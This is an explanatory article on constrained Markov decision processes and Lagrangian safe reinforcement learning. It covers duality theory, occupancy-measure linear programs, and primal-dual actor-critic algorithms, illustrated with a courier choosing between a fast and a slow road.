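# Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Lagrangian Safe Reinforcement Learning: Methods, Limits, and Why They Do Not Carry Over Directly to Two-Player Games

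## What does a constrained Markov decision process ask an agent to do?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly, trying to earn as much reward as possible while keeping one or more measured costs within stated limits. It comes from operations research and control engineering, and is now the standard model in safe reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that the agent not cause crashes, injuries or broken equipment in pursuit of reward.

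In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) credit the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph, as most of the field does. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) had already solved a version with a single constraint, with computer and communication systems in mind.

### States, actions and returns

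A CMDP extends the ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP. A state describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what happens next; for a delivery robot, it might include the robot's position, load and battery charge. In each state s, the agent picks an action a, and the transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent also receives a reward r(s, a), a single number, at each step.

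A policy π is the agent's rule for acting, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state, while a randomised policy spreads it over several. Either kind is stationary if these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the time step or earlier states and actions.

The score of a policy is its expected discounted return,

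J_r(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ],

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return, and a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 10. The expectation averages over the starting state, the transitions and any coin-tossing in the policy itself. Solving the MDP means finding a policy with the highest J_r.

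*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) compares constrained MDPs with ordinary ones, in which some deterministic stationary policy is always optimal from every starting state. The agent in an ordinary MDP therefore doesn't need to randomize, remember its history, or know where it will start. Most of these guarantees are lost once the agent has to stay within a budget.

### Costs and budgets

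A CMDP keeps all of the above and adds a cost function c(s, a), which might be 1 whenever the robot bumps into something and 0 otherwise. Costs accumulate exactly as rewards do, into an expected discounted cost J_c(π). The designer then names a budget d, and the problem becomes:

maximise J_r(π) over all policies π, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. A policy is feasible if it stays within every budget, and if no policy is feasible, the problem has no solution. Each budget must be set on the scale of the discounted sum of costs. A cost of 1 on every step with γ = 0.9 totals 10, so a designer who will tolerate that cost on half the steps should set d = 5.

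A limit on expected total cost is one of several ways to express safety. Other constraints apply at every step, or must hold with certainty rather than on average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common formulations and describe the expected-cost limit as among the most popular, which they attribute to mathematical convenience. Cost has the same form as reward, so the return of a weighted sum of the two is the weighted sum of their returns, and much of the existing theory still applies.

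A simple example is a courier who has one delivery to make and can take either of two roads. The fast road earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 1, which might represent a near miss with traffic. The slow road earns a reward of 3 and has a cost of 0. The budget limits expected cost to 0.5. There is one state and one decision, so discounting doesn't matter, and a policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the fast road. Expected reward is 10p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 7p, and expected cost is p. Expected reward rises with p, so the best policy sets p to 0.5, the highest value the budget allows, and earns an expected reward of 6.5.

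### Why state a limit instead of setting a penalty?

Instead of setting a budget, a designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. With a penalty of 6, the fast road is worth 4 and the slow road 3, so the courier always takes the fast road and incurs double the permitted cost. Raising the penalty to 8 lowers the fast road's value to 2, so the courier never takes it. Neither version includes the limit of 0.5 that the designer cared about.

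Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against hand-set penalties in deep learning generally, not only in reinforcement learning. They argue that a penalty coefficient sets the rate of exchange between performance and cost, but sets the level of cost only indirectly. Finding a coefficient that gives the desired level therefore takes trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In one example, the task was to train a neural network with at least half of its parameters removed, and a systematic search needed seven runs to find a coefficient that came within a percentage point of the target. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, the six largest pushed it to 75% or more, and none landed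 on 70%. They concede that a finer search would probably have found one that did, but it would have needed more training runs, which is their objection to the method.

Their other main argument concerns accountability, and it would hold even if tuning took no effort. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes a safety requirement, as raising a limit does, but it can pass for routine tuning. With a stated limit, people can check whether the courier's average cost is at most 0.5, and anyone who wants to allow 0.6 has to change the number openly.

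In some engineering problems, limits are set in advance. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks in which a user could sign a contract guaranteeing bounds on delay, lost data and throughput throughout the connection, provided the user's own traffic kept to agreed terms. An operator with such contracts does not need to decide how much revenue a given delay is worth, because the contract already sets the delay bound.

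Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for soft preferences and for quantities with no obvious threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem warrants. A limit can also be badly chosen. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a cost bound of zero may ruin the reward. In the courier example, setting d = 0 leaves only the slow road, and earnings fall from 6.5 to 3.

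### Why the best policy may toss a coin

The courier has only two deterministic policies. Always taking the fast road breaks the budget, and always taking the slow road earns 3. Randomising with the coin earns 3.5 more. The courier needs to randomise with only one constraint, although Kushwaha and colleagues connect that need with having several.

However, an optimal policy needs little randomisation. Beutler and Ross proved that with a single constraint, the optimal policy is either deterministic or a mixture of two deterministic policies, with a biased coin deciding between them at each step. They worked with long-run averages instead of discounted sums, and assumed that one particular state is reachable from every state under every deterministic policy. For discounted problems, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) shows that with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy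 uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy would. A robot with a thousand states and two constraints therefore needs at most two extra actions in total across all states.

Memory can sometimes replace randomisation. If the courier made a delivery every day and the limit applied to the long-run average, alternating between the roads would meet it exactly. But memory never achieves more than randomisation does, because for any policy there is a stationary randomised policy that takes each action in each state with the same discounted frequency, and so has the same return and cost. Szepesvári gives the proof and credits the result to Altman's book.

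People may still object to randomising. If a website chooses what a customer sees at random, Szepesvári notes, somebody will ask who is accountable and how to reproduce the outcome. But forbidding randomisation makes the problem harder to solve, as well as losing reward. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. The proof, which the post attributes to Eugene Feinberg, takes the classic puzzle of whether a directed graph has a route that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start, and turns it into a CMDP. The vertices become states, the outgoing edges become actions, and the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves a chosen home vertex. In a graph with N vertices, a deterministic policy that traces such a route returns home every N steps and collects 1 + γ^N + γ^2N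 + …, and no other deterministic policy collects exactly that sum. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can force the return to equal that value, so deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies them solves the puzzle. If randomised policies are allowed and the constraints share one discount factor, the feasibility question becomes a set of linear inequalities, which is far easier to solve.

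The coin also bears on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. If the courier's reward favours one road, the best policy always takes that road. If it makes the roads equal, every policy is equally good, including the one that always drives fast and breaks the budget. So no single reward on these two roads picks out the half-and-half policy. Szepesvári concludes more generally that a CMDP cannot be rewritten as an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions.

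### Why the starting point matters

Suppose the courier starts some mornings at a second depot, whose only road is safe and has zero cost. If a share β of mornings begin at the original depot, with its two roads, the average cost is βp, so the budget of 0.5 allows p to be as high as 0.5/β. When every morning begins at the original depot, the courier can take the fast road half the time, as before. When 80% of mornings begin there, the courier can take it on 62.5% of those mornings, and when half do, on all of them.

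The two roads are the same as before, but the safe mornings elsewhere leave some of the budget unused, and the courier uses it here. Szepesvári gives a similar two-state example, in which the best probability of staying put is (2β − 1)/β, where β > 1/2 is the probability of starting in the left-hand state.

Because of this, dynamic programming, the usual way of solving MDPs, can fail. It works backwards from the end and relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which states that the rest of an optimal plan must itself be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a constrained problem may have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle. The two depots suggest why. When half the mornings begin at each, the optimal plan at the original depot is to drive fast every time, but for that depot alone the plan has an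 expected cost of 1 and would be infeasible. Whether an action is acceptable in one state depends on how much of the budget the policy uses in all the others.

### Games, saddle points and the minimax theorem

The usual way to solve a CMDP borrows an idea from game theory. In a zero-sum matrix game, one player picks a row of a table and the other picks a column at the same time. The column player then pays the row player the amount in the chosen cell, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

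The courier, back at the single depot, now plays a game against an auditor who wants the courier's net pay to be as low as possible. The auditor can choose between two tariffs. The first ignores cost. The second charges the courier 14 for each unit of cost above the budget of 0.5 and pays the courier 14 for each unit below it. Under the second tariff, the courier loses 7 on the fast road, which is 0.5 over budget, and gains 7 on the slow road, which is 0.5 under.

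| Courier's net pay | Tariff 0 | Tariff 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast road | 10 | 3 |
| Slow road | 3 | 10 |

A saddle point of a table like this is an entry that is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. Neither player would want to move away from it alone. At every entry in this table, one of the players would rather switch, so it has no saddle point. The outcome therefore depends on who commits first. The courier gets 3 if it has to announce a road before the auditor picks a tariff, and 10 if the auditor has to announce a tariff first.

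Now let both of them randomise. If the courier takes the fast road with probability p, expected pay is 3 + 7p under the first tariff and 10 − 7p under the second. The worse of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 0.5, and there it is 6.5. The auditor can do the same sum, and by choosing each tariff half the time can hold the courier to 6.5 whichever road the courier prefers. The gap between 3 and 10 has closed. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it always closes in a finite zero-sum game. Write A for the table, and x and y for the probabilities with which the players choose rows and columns. The minimax theorem states that

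max over x of min over y of xᵀAy = min over y of max over x of xᵀAy.

The common number is the value of the game. A pair of mixed strategies that attains it is again a saddle point, meaning the row player cannot raise the payoff by changing x alone and the column player cannot lower it by changing y alone. The theorem assumes that the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities and that each player can choose any mixture, whatever the other does.

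At a saddle point, each player's strategy must be a best response to the other's. Szepesvári illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays all three moves equally often, Alice breaks even on average with any strategy, including rock every time. But playing rock every time is not part of a saddle point, since Bob could switch to paper and win.

The auditor's game has a value of 6.5, the same amount the courier earned under the budget, and the courier uses the same mixture in both. *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021) treats constrained problems in general as zero-sum games between the agent and an opponent. The Lagrangian method does the same, with an opponent who can set any tariff of zero or more.

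## Why can a constraint be replaced by a weighted penalty?

Suppose the auditor in the courier's game is no longer limited to tariffs of 0 and 14 and can set any rate λ ≥ 0. An agent with policy π then nets

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) + λ(d − J_c(π)).

This function is the Lagrangian, and λ is the multiplier. For any given λ, λd is constant, so maximising L over policies means maximising the return of a single reward, r − λc. The multiplier is therefore a penalty coefficient like those designers set by hand, and any method for ordinary MDPs can be used to search for the best policy under it.

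If the agent has to commit to a policy before the auditor picks λ, going over budget is ruinous, because the auditor can raise λ without limit. Against a policy within budget, the auditor can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the agent with J_r(π). The agent should therefore choose the feasible policy with the highest reward. The value of that policy, V*, is the answer to the original constrained problem. Strong duality holds if the agent nets the same amount when the auditor has to commit first:

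max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ).

The right-hand side does not constrain the policy and involves only a choice of penalty. The difference between the two sides is the duality gap. If the gap is not zero, no penalty coefficient reproduces the constrained value.

### The dual function

The dual function, D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ), is the highest penalized return the agent can achieve for a fixed λ ≥ 0. It is never less than V*, because the best feasible policy stays within budget and so has a penalized return of at least V* at every λ, and another policy may do better. This inequality, called weak duality, holds without any assumptions about the problem.

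D is also convex, however complicated the policies are. Each policy's penalized return is a straight line in λ with slope d − J_c(π), and D(λ) is the maximum of these lines over all policies. A maximum of straight lines is convex, so any local minimum of D is also a global minimum.

For the courier, who takes the fast road with probability p,

L(p, λ) = 3 + 7p + λ(0.5 − p) = 3 + 0.5λ + (7 − λ)p.

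When λ is below 7 the courier does best with p = 1, and when it is above 7 with p = 0. The dual function is therefore

D(λ) = 3 + 0.5λ + max(0, 7 − λ).

| Multiplier λ | Courier's best road | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 10 |
| 6 | Fast | 7 |
| 7 | Either | 6.5 |
| 8 | Slow | 7 |
| 14 | Slow | 10 |

The minimum is 6.5, at λ = 7. The courier earned the same amount under the budget, so there is no gap. The hand-set penalties of 6 and 8 fell on either side of the right value. At 7 the two roads tie, so the multiplier alone doesn't determine the even split.

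If the courier may not randomise, the dual function stays the same, because at every λ one of the two roads is already a best choice. But the best deterministic policy within budget is the slow road, which earns 3, so the duality gap is 3.5. The gap was zero before only because the courier could mix the roads. Proving strong duality for larger problems requires showing that an agent can always mix two policies in the right way.

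### Averaging two policies

Mixing policies is easy with a single decision, because reward and cost are linear in p, but it is harder with two. Suppose the fast road has a junction halfway along, and the courier earns a bonus of 1 only by choosing the fast branch both at the depot, with probability p, and at the junction, with probability q. The expected bonus is pq. Always driving fast earns 1 and always driving slowly earns 0, but p = q = 0.5 earns only 0.25. The expected bonus is therefore not concave in (p, q), since a concave function would give at least the average of the two, 0.5.

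The feasible set can also be nonconvex. Suppose choosing the fast branch twice incurs a cost of 1 instead of earning a bonus, and the budget is 0.1. The policies (p, q) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) never incur the cost, but the policy halfway between them has an expected cost of 0.25 and is infeasible. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a small CMDP with both defects. The textbook duality theorem, restated in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), assumes a convex problem, so it does not apply to policies written as action probabilities.

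The courier can still get the average of the two policies' outcomes by tossing a coin once, before leaving the depot, and driving the whole trip either fast or slowly depending on the result. The expected bonus is then 0.5. Setting p = q = 0.5 instead averages the policies' action probabilities. A change of variables makes it possible to average outcomes in any CMDP.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

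The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s_0 = s, a_0 = a) + γ P(s_1 = s, a_1 = a) + γ² P(s_2 = s, a_2 = a) + …].

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. To find the return of a policy, multiply each entry by the reward for that pair and add up the results:

(1 − γ) J_r(π) = Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a), and (1 − γ) J_c(π) = Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a).

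Both are linear in ν. (Reward and cost must share the same discount factor, or each would need an occupancy measure of its own.)

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent can't spend time in a state without getting there. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, then for every state

Σ_a ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′, a′} ν(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′).

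The left side is the share of time spent in s, and the right side is the share that comes from starting there plus the share that flows in from other pairs. For example, the courier's share of time at the junction must equal γ times the share spent choosing the fast branch at the depot. Conversely, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes, every non-negative table that satisfies these flow constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy.

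The CMDP then becomes a linear program, meaning a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

maximise Σ ν(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ ν(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d, the flow constraints, and ν(s, a) ≥ 0.

To turn a solution back into a policy, divide each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = ν(s, a) / Σ_{a′} ν(s, a′).

In states that the agent never visits, the policy can choose any action. For the courier who tosses one coin at the depot, the formula gives p = 0.5 and q = 1. The courier randomises at the depot and always takes the fast branch at the junction, because the courier reaches the junction only if the coin came up fast. This policy also earns a bonus of 0.5, and the courier does not need to remember the coin toss.

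The linear program also shows why optimal policies need so little randomisation. It has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, where there are at most as many positive entries as flow constraints and budgets combined. There is one flow constraint per state. If the agent visits every state, each state has at least one positive entry, which leaves at most M extra actions for M budgets. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that K constraints never require randomising in more than K states, provided that every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that some optimal policy randomises only in the early steps and is deterministic and stationary after that.

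Solving the linear program directly requires the transition probabilities, which appear in its flow constraints. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* that a learning agent in a realistic environment does not have these probabilities. The Lagrangian is useful because an agent can estimate reward and cost from experience alone.

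### Why the gap closes

In a finite problem, a weighted penalty can replace the constraint because the problem can be written as a linear program, and a linear program with a finite optimum has the same value as its dual. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) prove strong duality this way in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. Altman had already shown in the 1990s, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, that the linear programs for a broader class of CMDPs have no duality gap under suitable conditions.

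Reinforcement learning researchers usually cite the proof in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019). The proof covers continuous states and actions, such as positions and steering angles, and any number of constraints. It assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, that the agent may use any distribution over actions, and that the Slater condition holds, meaning that some policy meets every constraint with some margin.

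Let v(b) be the highest reward achievable under a budget of b, so that v(d) = V*. Paternain and colleagues call v the perturbation function, and the main step in their argument is to show that it is concave.

Take two budgets, b₁ and b₂, with best policies π₁ and π₂ and occupancy measures ν₁ and ν₂. For any weight α between 0 and 1, the mixture αν₁ + (1 − α)ν₂ is also an occupancy measure. With finitely many states this follows from the linearity of the flow constraints, and for continuous spaces the proof relies on a 1988 theorem of Vivek Borkar. Some policy therefore has this mixture as its occupancy measure. Because reward and cost are linear in ν, the policy earns exactly αv(b₁) + (1 − α)v(b₂), and its cost is at most αb₁ + (1 − α)b₂. The best policy under that intermediate budget must do at least as well, so

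v(αb₁ + (1 − α)b₂) ≥ αv(b₁) + (1 − α)v(b₂),

which is the definition of concavity.

Paternain and colleagues then apply a general theorem, Fenchel–Moreau, by which concavity and the Slater condition together rule out a gap. A picture gives the reason. Plot v(b) against b. Since the curve is concave, some straight line touches it at b = d and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call the slope of that line λ*. It can't be negative, because a larger budget never lowers the best reward. Any policy π has a cost of J_c(π) and earns at most the best reward for a budget of that size, so

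J_r(π) ≤ v(J_c(π)) ≤ V* + λ*(J_c(π) − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ V* for every policy π, so D(λ*) ≤ V*. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so D(λ*) = V* and the duality gap is zero.

For the courier, v(b) rises in a straight line from 3 at b = 0 to 10 at b = 1 and is flat after that. Its slope at 0.5 is 7, the optimal multiplier. Economists call this slope a shadow price, the rate at which the best value improves as the limit relaxes. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 lets the courier earn 7.2 instead of 6.5, a gain of 7 × 0.1. If the courier can't randomise, v(b) is 3 until b reaches 1 and then jumps to 10. This step is not concave. A straight line that stays above it can get no lower than 6.5 at b = 0.5, where v(b) is 3, which leaves the gap of 3.5.

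The duality gap can be zero even without randomization. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the same perturbation argument to prove this for deterministic policies in continuous spaces. When the state varies continuously, a deterministic policy can mix two actions by taking one in part of the state space and the other in the rest.

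The argument also extends to long-run averages, although stationary policies may not be able to produce every table that satisfies the flow constraints. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) studies problems in which the agent can travel between any two states that it could keep revisiting. In these problems, the tables that stationary policies can't produce all lie on the boundary of the region, and none is a corner. Leaving them out doesn't change the best value of a linear objective, so strong duality still holds.

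Paternain and colleagues observe that, because of strong duality, varying the cost limit and varying the penalty coefficient produce the same set of best trade-offs between reward and cost. However, no simple formula gives the coefficient for a desired limit.

### How large can the multiplier be?

The Slater condition also gives a ceiling on the optimal multiplier. Suppose a strictly safe policy π̄ keeps its cost at least ξ below the budget. The agent could use π̄ against λ*, so

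V* = D(λ*) ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ*(d − J_c(π̄)) ≥ J_r(π̄) + λ*ξ,

and rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (V* − J_r(π̄)) / ξ.

The upper bound on the multiplier is the best value minus the value of the safe policy, divided by the slack. For the courier, the slow road has a value of 3 and a slack of 0.5, so the bound is (6.5 − 3)/0.5 = 7. Here the bound equals the multiplier because the slow road is one of the courier's best choices at λ = 7. In general the bound is looser.

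V* is unknown before training, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy's value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so λ* is at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100 when the slack ξ is 1 and 10,000 when ξ is 0.01. Ding and colleagues cap the multiplier in their algorithm at twice this bound. They consider the Slater condition mild because designers usually know of a policy that is safe by a comfortable margin.

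That is reasonable for a courier with a slow road, but if costs can't be negative, no policy can come in under a budget of zero, so the condition fails. With d = 0, the courier's dual function is 3 + max(0, 7 − λ). Its minimum is 3, the reward of the slow road, so there is still no duality gap. But every multiplier from 7 upwards is now optimal, so the optimal multipliers no longer have an upper limit. Infinite problems can have no finite optimal multiplier at all. This would happen if v(b) rose like the square root of b from b = 0, because only a vertical line would touch the curve at its starting point.

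Slack also lets a designer allow for errors in the model. Zaccaria and colleagues study an agent that can't see the full state, and treat its last few observations and actions as if they were the state. They assume that older observations lose their influence on the agent's beliefs at a steady rate. Under that assumption, the error in a policy's estimated cost is at most δ, which shrinks geometrically as the window gets longer. If the designer lowers the budget by δ, any policy that meets the lower budget in the model also meets the original budget in reality. Lowering the budget sacrifices some reward, but the upper bound on the multiplier limits this loss. The method needs a safe policy whose slack under the original budget is more than 2δ.

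### Neural networks and other parametrised policies

The theorem allows the agent any distribution over actions, whereas a neural network of a given size can produce only some of these distributions. Paternain and colleagues measure the shortfall with a number ε. For every policy, some setting of the network's parameters must give action probabilities that differ from the policy's by at most ε in total, in every state. Discounting limits how much these differences add up over an infinite run, so the occupancy measures of the policy and the network differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total.

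With such a network, the dual problem has a value no higher than V*, and no lower than V* minus

(B_r + λ_ε B_c) ε / (1 − γ),

where values are averages per step. B_r and B_c bound the size of the reward and the cost, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. Paternain and colleagues conclude that parametrising the policy costs almost nothing. But at γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, and a budget with little slack can make λ_ε large as well, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is very small.

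Paternain and colleagues illustrate the effect in a grid world where an agent must cross from left to right by one of two bridges. The bridge on the shorter route is unsafe, and the agent must avoid it with 99% probability. When they computed the best policy exactly for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. They then made the policy coarser by forcing groups of squares to share the same action probabilities. The gap grew as the groups got larger, and with very large groups the agent never learned a successful policy.

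Paternain and colleagues also concede that most networks in use don't meet their condition, because they typically output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. A network that outputs an average steering angle with a little noise can aim the courier at the left road, the right road or the verge between them. It can't represent an even chance of left or right, which is the kind of policy the budget may require.

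### Premises of the proof

The mixing argument requires fixed transition probabilities, expected costs that add up over time, and a single decision-maker.

If the transition probabilities are not fixed, there is no single set of flow constraints. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, consider an agent that knows only a range of possible transition probabilities and wants guarantees for the worst case. The worst case for reward may differ from the worst case for cost, and both can change with the policy. A policy's occupancy measure may lie halfway between those of two other policies under one set of probabilities but not under another, so the proof of concavity fails. Ma and colleagues construct an example with two states and two actions in which the duality gap is strictly positive.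 One action keeps the agent in the rewarding state with a probability that could be anywhere in an interval, and the gap disappears if the interval shrinks to a point. They note that a gap removes the usual guarantee that algorithms based on multipliers will succeed, but does not prove that every such algorithm will fail. They also cite Zhang and colleagues (2024), who prove that strong duality holds again for a different set of policies.

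The constraint must be on a sum of costs because an occupancy measure does not record which costs occur in the same run. A robot that bumps into something twice on half of its trips and a robot that bumps into something once on every trip both average one bump per trip. If each bump costs 1, the largest cost on a trip averages 0.5 for the first robot and 1 for the second. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that limiting this peak cost can leave a duality gap even when the Slater condition holds.

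Designers can sometimes replace a safety requirement that is not additive with one that is. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent that must stay inside a safe region for a whole episode with high probability. For 100 steps and a probability of 95%, keeping the expected share of steps outside the region to at most 0.05% is enough. This limit is additive, so the theorem applies, but it is stricter than the original requirement. A policy that spends 4% of its episodes entirely outside the region can meet the 95% target yet exceed the limit by a factor of 80. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) takes a similar approach to constraints that give extra weight to bad outcomes, replacing each reward r with t − max(0, t − r)/β, where t is a chosen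 threshold and β sets the weight on shortfalls. For any fixed t, this is again a bounded reward that adds up over time, so there is no duality gap.

The remaining premise is that one decision-maker controls every action that affects the transitions. If a second player's actions affect them too, P(s′ | s, a) has no definite value until that player's policy is fixed. Against any one fixed opponent policy, the agent faces an ordinary CMDP, and the theorem applies. But changing the opponent's policy changes the flow constraints and the set of occupancy measures, and possibly the optimal multiplier. An agent that must prepare for every opponent policy is in much the same position as one that doesn't know its transition probabilities.

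## How do Lagrangian algorithms adjust the policy and the penalty weight?

Strong duality guarantees that a single agent's constraint has a matching multiplier, but it doesn't give the multiplier's value. Lagrangian algorithms search for that value during training. The algorithm compares the current policy's average cost with the budget, then raises λ if the cost is above budget and lowers it if the cost is below. Meanwhile, it keeps improving the policy on the penalised reward r − λc. A single training run therefore replaces the separate runs needed to test each penalty set by hand.

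### The basic loop

Most of these algorithms are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, usually a neural network with parameters θ. A critic is a learned estimate of the policy's expected return from each state, which the algorithm uses to estimate advantages. The reward advantage A_r(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s minus the policy's average return from s. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the same difference for cost.

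```
start with λ = 0, a policy π, and critics for reward and cost
repeat:
    run π for a batch of episodes, recording rewards and costs
    estimate J_c, the policy's expected cost, from the batch
    estimate the advantages A_r and A_c with the critics
    improve π on the penalised advantage A_r − λ A_c
    update the critics to fit the new data
    λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))
```

The algorithm improves the policy by moving θ in the direction of the average of (A_r − λA_c) ∇ log π(a | s) over the recorded steps. This makes actions with a positive penalised advantage, A_r − λA_c, more likely and the others less likely. For a courier who takes the fast road half the time, the fast road's reward is 3.5 above average and its cost is 0.5 above average. Its penalised advantage is therefore 3.5 − 0.5λ, which is positive when λ is below 7 and negative when it is above 7.

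The budget d appears only in the last line. The step size η sets how much λ changes for a given violation. With η = 2, an average cost of 0.9 against a budget of 0.5 raises λ by 0.8.

### Why the multiplier moves more slowly than the policy

If the policy is already the best one for the current λ, the last line of the loop is a gradient descent step on the dual function D(λ). By the envelope theorem, the slope of D is then d − J_c(π), so adding η(J_c(π) − d) moves λ towards the minimum.

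If the policy has not yet adapted to the current multiplier λ, the next update can move λ in the wrong direction. Suppose λ has just jumped from 6 to 8, which is too high, but the courier still takes the fast road 90% of the time. The observed cost is then 0.9, so the update raises λ again.

An algorithm could avoid this by training the policy to convergence at every value of λ, but then each multiplier update would require solving a full reinforcement learning problem, as Ding and colleagues point out. Primal-dual methods take a small policy step instead and make the multiplier's steps smaller still. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error that results. After K updates with a constant step size η, the best multiplier found so far has a dual value within

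(λ_0 − λ*)² / (2ηK) + ηG²/2 + (average policy error)

of the minimum, where G bounds the size of J_c − d. The policy error at each update is the difference between the best penalised return for the current λ and the return that the policy actually achieves. A small η makes the first term shrink slowly, and a large η leaves a permanent error in the second. Neither choice removes the third term, which depends on how well the policy keeps up.

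*An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005) analyses its algorithm using the envelope theorem and stochastic approximation on several time scales. *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) credits it as the first actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs. An ordinary actor-critic method needs two time scales, a fast one for the critic and a slower one for the actor, because the critic must evaluate a policy that keeps changing. The constrained version adds a third, slowest one for the multiplier.

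In the theory, the step sizes at update k might be k^−0.6 for the critic, k^−0.8 for the actor and 1/k for the multiplier. Each sequence has an infinite sum, so the steps can cover any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so the noise averages out. The ratios of the multiplier's step size to the actor's and of the actor's to the critic's both tend to zero, so eventually the multiplier hardly moves while the policy adapts, and the policy hardly moves while the critic evaluates it.

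### From Borkar's algorithm to PPO-Lagrangian

Borkar's proof covered long-run average costs and a critic that stores a number for every state in a table. Such a table is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles. *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation* (Bhatnagar, 2010) developed a version for discounted costs and several constraints that replaces the table with a formula with adjustable parameters.

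Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, applied the approach to deep neural networks. Their algorithm, RCPO, trains a single critic on the penalised reward r − λc, so it can use most existing actor-critic software with little change. It updates the multiplier λ using the original constraint, which need not be a discounted sum. In one of their tests, a simulated Mars rover must keep its crash probability below a threshold. The critic learns from a discounted crash penalty, because critics need a quantity that adds up step by step, while the algorithm adjusts λ using the measured crash rate.

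Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within budget if every local minimum of the discounted penalty is feasible. The courier example satisfies this assumption because its only minimum is the slow road. A robot might not satisfy it if it is already over budget and stuck among hazards where every small change in behaviour raises the cost. In that case, they note, the constraint only discourages costly behaviour and does not ensure feasibility. The theorem also guarantees only a feasible policy, which may earn much less reward than the optimal one, although Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, cite RCPO as converging to the optimal policy.

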